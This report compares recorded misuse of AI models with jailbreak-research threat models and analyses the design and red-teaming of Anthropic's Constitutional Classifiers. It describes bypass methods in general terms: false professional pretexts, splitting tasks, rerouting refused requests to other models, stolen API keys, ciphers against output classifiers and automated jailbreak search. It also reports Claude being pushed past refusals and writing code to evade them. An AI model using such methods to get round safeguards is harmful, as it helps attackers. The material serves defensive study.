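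Most planted text on the public web is much cruder. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they confirmed. More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt the agent, for example by making it print random numbers. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Website operators had planted 78% of the instructions on their own sites, often to keep AI companies from copying the site or to expose automated visitors. Google searched billions of crawled pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google's researchers mostly found what looked like experiments and pranks.

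Most people who plant instructions on web pages copy a well-known phrase and don't revise it, so a defence that stops only static attacks would stop most of the planted instructions an agent encounters while browsing. Benchmarks instead model an attacker who wants a specific harmful action and revises the text until it works.

However, these searches are better at finding crude attackers than skilled ones. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an injection that reads like ordinary content. Web searches also do not cover private inboxes, where the fake invoices arrived. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents, which could give people who now copy old phrases access to better injections.

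## What recorded attackers do, compared with what researchers assume

The main evidence of whether real attackers behave like the ones in researchers' threat models comes from cases that AI companies publish about people who misuse their own accounts. These people send their requests straight to the company, which can investigate them. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never have an account with the company whose model reads them.

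The most detailed collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not represent typical misuse. The table describes six of them.

| Attacker | Requests | Disguise | Response to refusals or bans | How the case came to light |
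|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a pro-Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic | News scripts, staff assessments, forged government documents | Gave political criteria neutral labels | Switched to anonymous sources when Claude refused to name real people as militants | Tip from outside investigators |
| Seller of election manipulation in Malaysia, linked to an Istanbul company | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | Presented the product as a defence against disinformation | Negotiated milder wording | Anthropic's own detection |
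| One person in Bangladesh | Batches of invented political news | None | Rotated through 29 accounts | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Iranian malware developer | Phishing pages and spyware | Split projects into harmless-looking web tasks | Moved work into later, smaller sessions | Not stated |
| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work | Tried various ways around the safeguards | Anthropic's own investigation |
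| Operator of an AI platform for virologists | Grant application for work that could make chikungunya virus more dangerous | Hid users' locations and used zero data retention | Sent refused requests to other models, and regained access within days of a ban | A classifier blocked the application |

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers many more attackers, with less detail about each. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse in cyber operations between March 2025 and March 2026.

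### Attackers who want work done

Jailbreak benchmarks consist mostly of questions with dangerous answers, but many recorded attackers wanted labour they would otherwise have had to hire. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineer of a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers without Claude. A China-based maker of dating apps had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks.

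Other companies report similar goals. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods to save time and avoid errors. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the most common malicious uses are research and troubleshooting, which ordinary users also want help with.

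A safeguard that looks for dangerous knowledge will miss much of this work. In the dating case, Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. The conversations didn't reveal that the company advertised its service as fully human, or how it made money from the deception, so even a classifier given both the question and the answer would lack this information.

Researchers also mostly test models in chat, while 80% of the attackers studied by Guru and colleagues misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About 69% of attackers wanted help developing tools, usually malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into, but these attackers had the highest average risk scores. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Better detection may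 explain part of that increase.

Some recorded users wanted dangerous knowledge, but they don't resemble the novice with no laboratory training. Anthropic describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, the biology classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons. These cases therefore don't show how well the safeguards work against a novice.

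### Disguises in plain language

Recorded attackers who disguise a request usually give it a false purpose rather than encode it in a cipher. A group that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and presented its own search for router flaws as an audit. Others posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where participants break into practice systems, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

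In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers gave Claude a false professional purpose and divided the work into separate tasks. They connected Claude Code to open-source tools for testing a network's defences, and Claude ran the tools itself, as Guru and colleagues describe. The attackers broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Security firms use the same kind of tools on their customers' networks, so many of the individual tasks would probably look the same in a test that the customer had permitted, and a model cannot easily check for that permission.

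Malware also uses false purposes. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a prompt that gives it a harmless role and then asks it where to tap on the victim's screen. That part of the prompt never changes, so it is a static attack in threat-model terms. A service that recognised the prompt could block every copy of the program that used it.

Some attackers hardly bothered with a disguise. The operator in Bangladesh requested stories with a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around Anthropic's ban on users in Iran. But they then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for.

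Splitting a task into smaller requests seems to help attackers in practice, as it does in laboratory tests of decomposition. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer in the table, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent once the developer broke the work into pieces. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so the size of the effect is unknown. In another case, a Russian buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was ordinary, but together they helped the buyer get around European trade controls.

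### Lone attackers and terrorist groups

In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues use the case as an example of a harmful task split into requests that look harmless.

It is weak evidence that he split the task deliberately. He may have asked each question when it occurred to him, without thinking about refusals. A search engine could probably have answered many such questions, so ChatGPT may have given him little uplift in Brown and colleagues' sense. The case is still a fair example of the defender's problem, because people ask about ammunition and fireworks for many ordinary reasons.

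There is less public evidence about organised terrorist groups. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic lists the types of attacker as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) treat the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a future event, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. Threat models for such attacks have to rely on tests of what language models can do, because there is no major case to learn from.

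### What attackers do after a refusal

The simplest response to a refusal is to rephrase the request, which sometimes works. One user, whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy, asked Claude for a weekly report on people who might cause unrest. Claude refused. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what the Chinese security services call "control".

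Other attackers take the refused request to another model. The virology platform's developer routed sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and a test failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a remedy for excessive refusals. The avian influenza researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, since the classifiers on stronger ones blocked this kind of work.

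The most systematic adaptation came from companies trying to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for this. One AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This process is close to the adaptive loop that researchers use. Anthropic says labs developed further techniques as its defences improved.

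A Russian espionage group ran an even more automated loop against security products. Its AI agents tested whether the products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group clearly had the skill to automate an adaptive attack, but Anthropic does not describe it using one on Claude's safeguards, and it may not have needed to.

### Stolen accounts and rival models

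Jailbreak studies usually give the attacker an account and examine what they type into it, but many recorded attackers work hard to get one. One French-speaking hacktivist built a program to search public software packages for API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. The hacktivist rotated the stolen keys to mix their own requests with those of the real owners. According to Anthropic, they targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 in a month of using only stolen keys.

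Other attackers create accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one group trying to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another group used software that pools accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI behind a single connection. Google's next report, in September 2026, again described attackers stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

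Someone with a supply of stolen keys may be able to replace a banned account at almost no cost, and the owner of each key pays for the requests. Large organisations can also keep accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

Resellers mix many people's histories in one account. In a few days, one relay sent tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block the work, partly because the application was about weakening a virus.

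Attackers have used several companies' models since at least early 2025. That February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described operations that had used, or tried to use, its models and those of another American lab. By October, OpenAI was finding this increasingly often. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating company, for example, used Claude to hold the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies for paid workers and a third model to edit pictures.

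If several models can do what an attacker wants, the attacker needs to get past only one model's safeguards. A company that improves its own safeguards may therefore protect its service without reducing total harm much.

### Jailbreaks on public forums

Public forums provide older evidence about how people write jailbreaks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat groups, code repositories and similar sources. They sorted the prompts into five categories:

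- Disguised intent, such as claiming that the request is research or a joke.
- Role play, with an invented character or scenario.
- Structured response, which requires the answer in a particular form, such as computer code or another language.
- Virtual AI simulation, in which the model imitates an AI with different rules.
- Hybrids of these methods.

None of this takes special equipment or much training. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants succeeded. They also built a tool that used a language model to repeatedly revise and retest failed prompts, which turned 729 of 766 failures (95%) into successes. These results come from older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2), and the strongest current models resist known techniques far better.

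Yu and colleagues deliberately restricted their collection to prompts that read naturally, so the absence of ciphers and gibberish suffixes is not evidence that nobody uses them. They also excluded prompts that had negative votes on the forums they searched automatically. Many of the people who posted prompts were hobbyists, so a prompt's popularity does not show how often anyone used it to cause harm.

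The companies' case studies don't show how common jailbreaking is either. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail about what the attackers did. To estimate a rate, a company would need to examine a random sample of all conversations, including those that its safeguards had passed as harmless. It would also have to separate people seeking harmful help from those who were curious or testing the model.

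### The realist argument and the reply

Some researchers think the field studies the wrong attacker. In the cases companies have published, attackers lie about their purpose, divide tasks and steal accounts, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' phrase "Real attackers don't compute gradients".

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a similar argument to language models. According to its abstract, research on worst-case attackers has a place. But people can write jailbreaks by hand much more easily than they can alter an image's pixels to fool a classifier, so the talk argues that automated optimisation has taken up too much of the literature. It also argues that researchers have not considered carefully enough whether the jailbreaks found this way matter for safety.

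The talk also criticises researchers for mostly ignoring attacks that take several messages. The record supports this, since many recorded operations lasted for weeks and some attackers kept files to carry their instructions from one session to the next. A test that allows one message per goal cannot measure how well a safeguard handles such an operation.

Another criticism is that the attack success rate can count permitted answers as successful attacks. Developers have moved away from models that refuse and lecture users whenever a topic is sensitive, but many benchmarks still score models against the older behaviour. If a developer's current policy allows answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions, a model that follows the policy perfectly would have an attack success rate of 30%, even though nobody had bypassed its safeguards.

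The main reply to the realists is that attackers use the cheapest method that works, so their behaviour reflects the defences they face today. Suppose that a piece of malware is worth $2,000 to an attacker, who has three ways to get a model to write it:

- Rewording refused requests costs $10.
- Splitting the work over several accounts costs $200.
- Running an automated search for a jailbreak costs $5,000.

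As long as all three work, the record will contain only reworded requests. If the service learns to block these, the attacker will start splitting the work. A defence that the developer had tested only against observed behaviour would then fail, even though the attacker was no more skilled.

The same example shows a limit of the reply. If the service also blocks the split requests, the attacker gives up, because the search costs more than the malware is worth. They may give up sooner if they can get the malware from another company's model for $50. Whether anyone will use a method depends on how much the attacker has to gain and what the alternatives cost, so the fact that nobody has used it yet is weak evidence that nobody will.

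Some recorded attackers adapt to better defences, while others switch to a weaker target. The labs that wanted Claude's reasoning kept inventing new techniques as the defences improved. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, first tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that its safeguards degraded the attack, and that Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhipu could get what it wanted more easily from other models.

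The case for testing against the strongest possible attacker is therefore best for a model that can do dangerous things no other model can. Attackers who need that help can't get it elsewhere, so blocking simple methods gives them a reason to try elaborate ones. For a model with many equally capable rivals, the realists have the better argument, because most attackers will probably switch to a rival before they try anything elaborate.

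### Who is missing from the record

A company can publish only the cases it finds. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. All of these are more likely to find careless attackers. If 100 crude attackers and 100 skilled ones use a service, and the company catches half of the crude ones but only 5% of the skilled ones, its records will contain 50 crude attackers and 5 skilled ones. Crude attackers will then seem ten times as common as skilled ones, even though the two groups are the same size.

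Anthropic learned of some cases only through outside tips. Investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group alerted it to the radio campaign, and OpenAI alerted it to fake grassroots posts in Kenya. The chikungunya investigation began because a classifier blocked a request. A successful disguise would have avoided that block, so the record probably understates how often disguises succeed, especially when attackers ask only a few questions and then leave.

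Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with any provider. Some of the people in Anthropic's cases used such models alongside Claude, including a Chinese military researcher who built software for suppressing air defences. Anthropic could tell that the researcher had an open-weight model because the researcher connected it to the same software, but Anthropic would not have found someone who used only a private model.

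A company that selects its most notable cases for publication creates a bias in the other direction, making attackers seem more sophisticated than they usually are. Companies also have commercial interests in the results. Anthropic accuses several competitors of copying its model, and it concludes from the biology cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which it already runs. This doesn't make its account false, and outsiders have confirmed parts of it. Microsoft, for example, published its own report on the method that the Russian espionage group used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. But outsiders cannot read most of the conversations the reports are based on.

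Companies may also mean different things by "attack". In February 2026, Google (2026) said that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models" by advanced state-backed groups. But its November 2025 report had described the attackers who posed as students, and in May 2026 Google called UNC2814's expert role a form of jailbreaking. Google apparently doesn't count a false pretext as a direct attack. A reader who saw only the February statement could easily conclude that state-backed groups never try to get around safeguards.

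Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, the best-protected models, but this result is also hard to interpret. The safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them to weaker models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse. Fable was available for only part of the period, and the public never had access to Mythos.

Paid testers do not fill these gaps completely, because their incentives differ from those of criminals. A tester's goal is to find a jailbreak, while a criminal needs one only as a means to something else. The company usually pays testers for their time or offers a prize, may exempt their accounts from bans, and will not report them to the police. A criminal risks losing the account, and perhaps being arrested, with each attempt. A tester might therefore spend 100 hours on a classifier that most criminals would abandon after one. But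 a state-backed group could spend longer than any tester, and it can use stolen accounts, which a legitimate tester would not.

### Research assumptions and the record

The table compares common assumptions in jailbreak research with the behaviour that companies have published.

| | Common research assumption | Recorded behaviour | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful answer to one question | Often finished work, such as software, propaganda or fraud | Companies publish selected cases |
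| Access | One working account, or the model's weights | Text access and coding agents, often through stolen keys, false identities or resellers | Misuse of private copies leaves no record with a provider |
| Disguise | Ciphers, role play or text optimised by a program | False professional purposes, vague wording and divided tasks, and sometimes no disguise | Successful disguises are the hardest to find |
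| Adaptation | None in static tests, or hundreds of scored attempts in adaptive ones | Rewording, smaller tasks or another model, with systematic testing by some labs that copy Claude | Reports rarely include every attempt |
| Persistence | A fixed number of attempts or hours | Often weeks or months, sometimes with new accounts after a ban | People who give up after one refusal rarely become published cases |
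| Several services | One model at a time | Several models in many of the published cases | Each company has records only of its own service |

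## Classifiers that read questions and answers together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the best-documented examples of a defence that changed as its developers learned more about attackers. The company published the first version in January 2025 and a redesigned one in January 2026, and it paid outsiders to attack both.

### A defence designed for the novice

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker much like the novice, a person without expertise who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They argue that a language model makes a serious difference to this person only if it answers nearly all of the many questions the project raises, in enough detail to act on, and reliably, since a non-expert can't check the answers.

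A universal jailbreak, which they define as a method that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, gives the novice all of this. They therefore aimed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, a goal that a system could meet while still giving away an occasional answer.

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one. Anthropic turns these rules into training data in three stages:

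1. A model without refusal training writes questions that cover the categories on both lists, and then answers them.
2. Other programs translate, reword and disguise these texts. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless texts and trains the classifiers on the mixture.

The permitted list helps prevent false alarms, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can also update the system quickly by editing the written rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real ones.

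The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's input. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the service could stop partway through. This output classifier did not receive the question. Sharma and colleagues knew that an answer in code could fool it, so they trained the input classifier to block any request that tried to set up a code. Coded answers could therefore still fool the output classifier if the input classifier missed such a request.

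### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws). Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards.

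The participants had more information than a customer would. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted passed on all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no participant got more than six answers even with all of their methods combined.

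Many of the better reports exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others made the model write at such length that it earned points for background detail. One report seemed to succeed on everything, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. The error would have let those tokens through even if the classifier had been perfect.

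To see what six answers out of ten could mean for a novice, suppose that a project has ten steps and that the novice has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the help a novice gets with a long project. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also leaves out what the novice could learn elsewhere, so the novice's true chance of finishing could be much higher.

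More seriously, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content. Out of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers, according to Anthropic. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

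The refusal rate is low partly because the subject is narrower. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the original rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the system's false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The test also used a fixed set of 10,000 jailbreaks, which were not adapted in response to the system.

The public had a chance to adapt in February 2025, when Anthropic put a version of its classifiers meant to block questions about chemical weapons online for a week. Together, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and called another borderline.

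Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to break than a real service. The demonstration's grader quickly told attackers whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real novice would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have updated them. The most successful methods included ciphers aimed at the output classifier and harmless words in place of the names of chemicals. Both exploit a classifier that reads only the answer.

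### Judging the exchange

In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, scattered fragments and coded answers also got past the separate checks.

The exchange classifier replaces both checks. It first judges only the question. Then, as the model writes, it judges each new batch of tokens together with the question and the answer so far. The service saves earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

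Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made the exchange classifier by giving the standard input classifier the answer as well as the question, and it needed no special training. They tested it with eight forbidden questions, and counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them at least half as well as an unprotected model would. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate checks on questions and answers, and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

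That is about half as many per query, but the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from a more capable model judging the answers. Its larger size is also why it needed 50% more computation than the separate checks.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues' next design, a cascade, runs a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on the exchanges the small one flags. Because a flag from the small classifier sends the exchange to the larger one instead of blocking it, the small classifier can raise many false alarms without the user noticing.

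The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for over three quarters of the remaining compute, so the next saving had to come from there.

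A cascade gives attackers another way in, because the second classifier never examines an exchange that the first one passes. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests, but an attacker with a new method might get past it. Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, but no single method that got the model to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

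### Probes inside the model

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses values that the protected model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe combines them into one probability:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. Multiplying each activation by its weight, then adding the products and b, gives a score z, which σ turns into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

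The probe needs very little computing. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can score very high, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens before applying σ to get a probability. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. The last token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average of about −1.4 gives about 20%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the consistent evidence gives a probability of 88%. In use, the service keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

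This smoothing presumably does little to help the novice, whose protocol would be far longer than 16 tokens. It might matter more if the dangerous part of an answer were a single word or number. Cunningham and colleagues found that larger windows made the probe worse.

Labels that describe whole exchanges also complicate training. Two conversations may start with the same innocent paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful, since half of the examples containing it are. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it is penalized heavily for confidently flagging any part of a harmless conversation.

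On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of harmful answers and did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The final system therefore uses the probe twice, first to screen every exchange and then to help score the ones it passes on. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the separate classifier's.

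Anthropic also expects a probe to be harder to fool, because a user can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the small number of successful attacks on the final system can't show how much of the system's strength comes from the probe being harder to fool.

### Comparing the four systems

The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results. Computing cost is relative to the separate checks.

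| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

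The saving in computing is the clearest result. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the separate checks. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater security is weaker because the counts are small. At the old system's rate of 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, attackers would have found about four in the final system, but they found one. If the true rate had not changed, a result this low would occur about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Judging the exchange probably helps, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer designs.

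The time attackers took to find flaws doesn't rank the systems either. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find against the separate checks and 100 against the exchange classifier. High-risk vulnerabilities, which need not work on every question, took an average of 33 hours against the cascade, and the only one found in the final system took 30. The attackers estimated these times themselves. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 between the campaigns.

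The strongest evidence for the final system is that about 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets the system to answer all eight questions at least half as well as an unprotected model would. But the cascade's bounty also produced none, and experts with automated tools later found some that worked against it.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of early 2025. The version of the old design in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic measured the final system's rate over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording what the system would have refused without letting it refuse anything.

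### Why most flags are false

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals probably affect honest users. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, one in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch 90% of the malicious ones. The service would then refuse 5,000 exchanges a day, of which 90 would be malicious. Only the refusal rate comes from a real system.

- The service refuses 0.05% of 10 million exchanges, which is 5,000.
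- Of the 100 malicious exchanges, it catches 90.
- The other 4,910 refusals are false alarms, or 98.2% of the total.

In general, if m is the malicious share of traffic, r the share of malicious exchanges that the classifiers catch, and f the share of all traffic that they flag, then

share of flags that are false = 1 − mr/f

The result depends heavily on m, which nobody outside the company knows and which the company itself can only estimate.

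| Malicious share of traffic | Malicious exchanges per day | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,100 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,910 | 98.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 4,991 | 99.8% |

Even if the classifiers caught all 100 malicious exchanges in the middle row, 98% of the flags would still be false. For half of the flags to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from 4,910 to 90.

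In Anthropic's test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. On this imaginary service, that is 550,000 exchanges a day, and the second stage clears about 545,000 of them. If the service relied on the probe alone, at the same threshold, it would refuse 110 times as many requests.

A flag therefore justifies withholding one answer, but it is weak evidence that the user is an attacker. A company can also reduce the harm of a false flag. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, the service sends it to Claude Opus 5, so a student with an innocent question still gets an answer.

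An average false-alarm rate also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemist may see many false alarms and a lawyer none. The problem is worst on Anthropic's most capable public models. Anthropic tells customers to expect frequent switches to a weaker model when they use Fable 5.2 for security work, and does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

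### Attackers with automated tools

The experts who broke the cascade and the UK AI Security Institute were not the attackers Sharma and colleagues had in mind. The institute's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, also beat Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), reports that this cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. Beating OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries.

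The money needed is about a hundredth of the novice's budget, but the main obstacle was skill. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the institute's help. The number of queries would also be an obstacle on an ordinary account. If half of the 660,000 queries triggered a flag and the service closed each account after five flags, the search would use up 66,000 accounts.

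Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. The classifiers could still be adequate against the less skilled attacker they were designed for.

Both companies developed specific countermeasures after the institute told them about the attack. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the attack is a general search method that attackers can use to look for a new weakness after each repair. It recommends looking for patterns across many interactions, which neither generation of Constitutional Classifiers does by itself.

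Other companies' newest models have had similar failures. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that a recent universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model using its fixed attacks.

### Repairing a classifier

Sharma and colleagues expected attackers to keep finding weaknesses and recommended combining classifiers with "rapid response". The idea comes from Peng and colleagues (2024), who proposed patching a system after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak, instead of trying to make it withstand every attack in advance. Anthropic's way of producing training data suits this approach because a language model can write many variations of a new jailbreak from a description, and the company can retrain the classifier on them.

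The company first has to learn that the jailbreak exists. It may find one by investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, which requires records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives research into jailbreaks as a reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. Outside testers also find jailbreaks. Davies describes the institute finding attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, reporting them and working with the companies on fixes.

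The best-known repair of 2026 began with a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

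Anthropic retrained a classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The retrained classifier raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would resist an attacker who adapted that technique.

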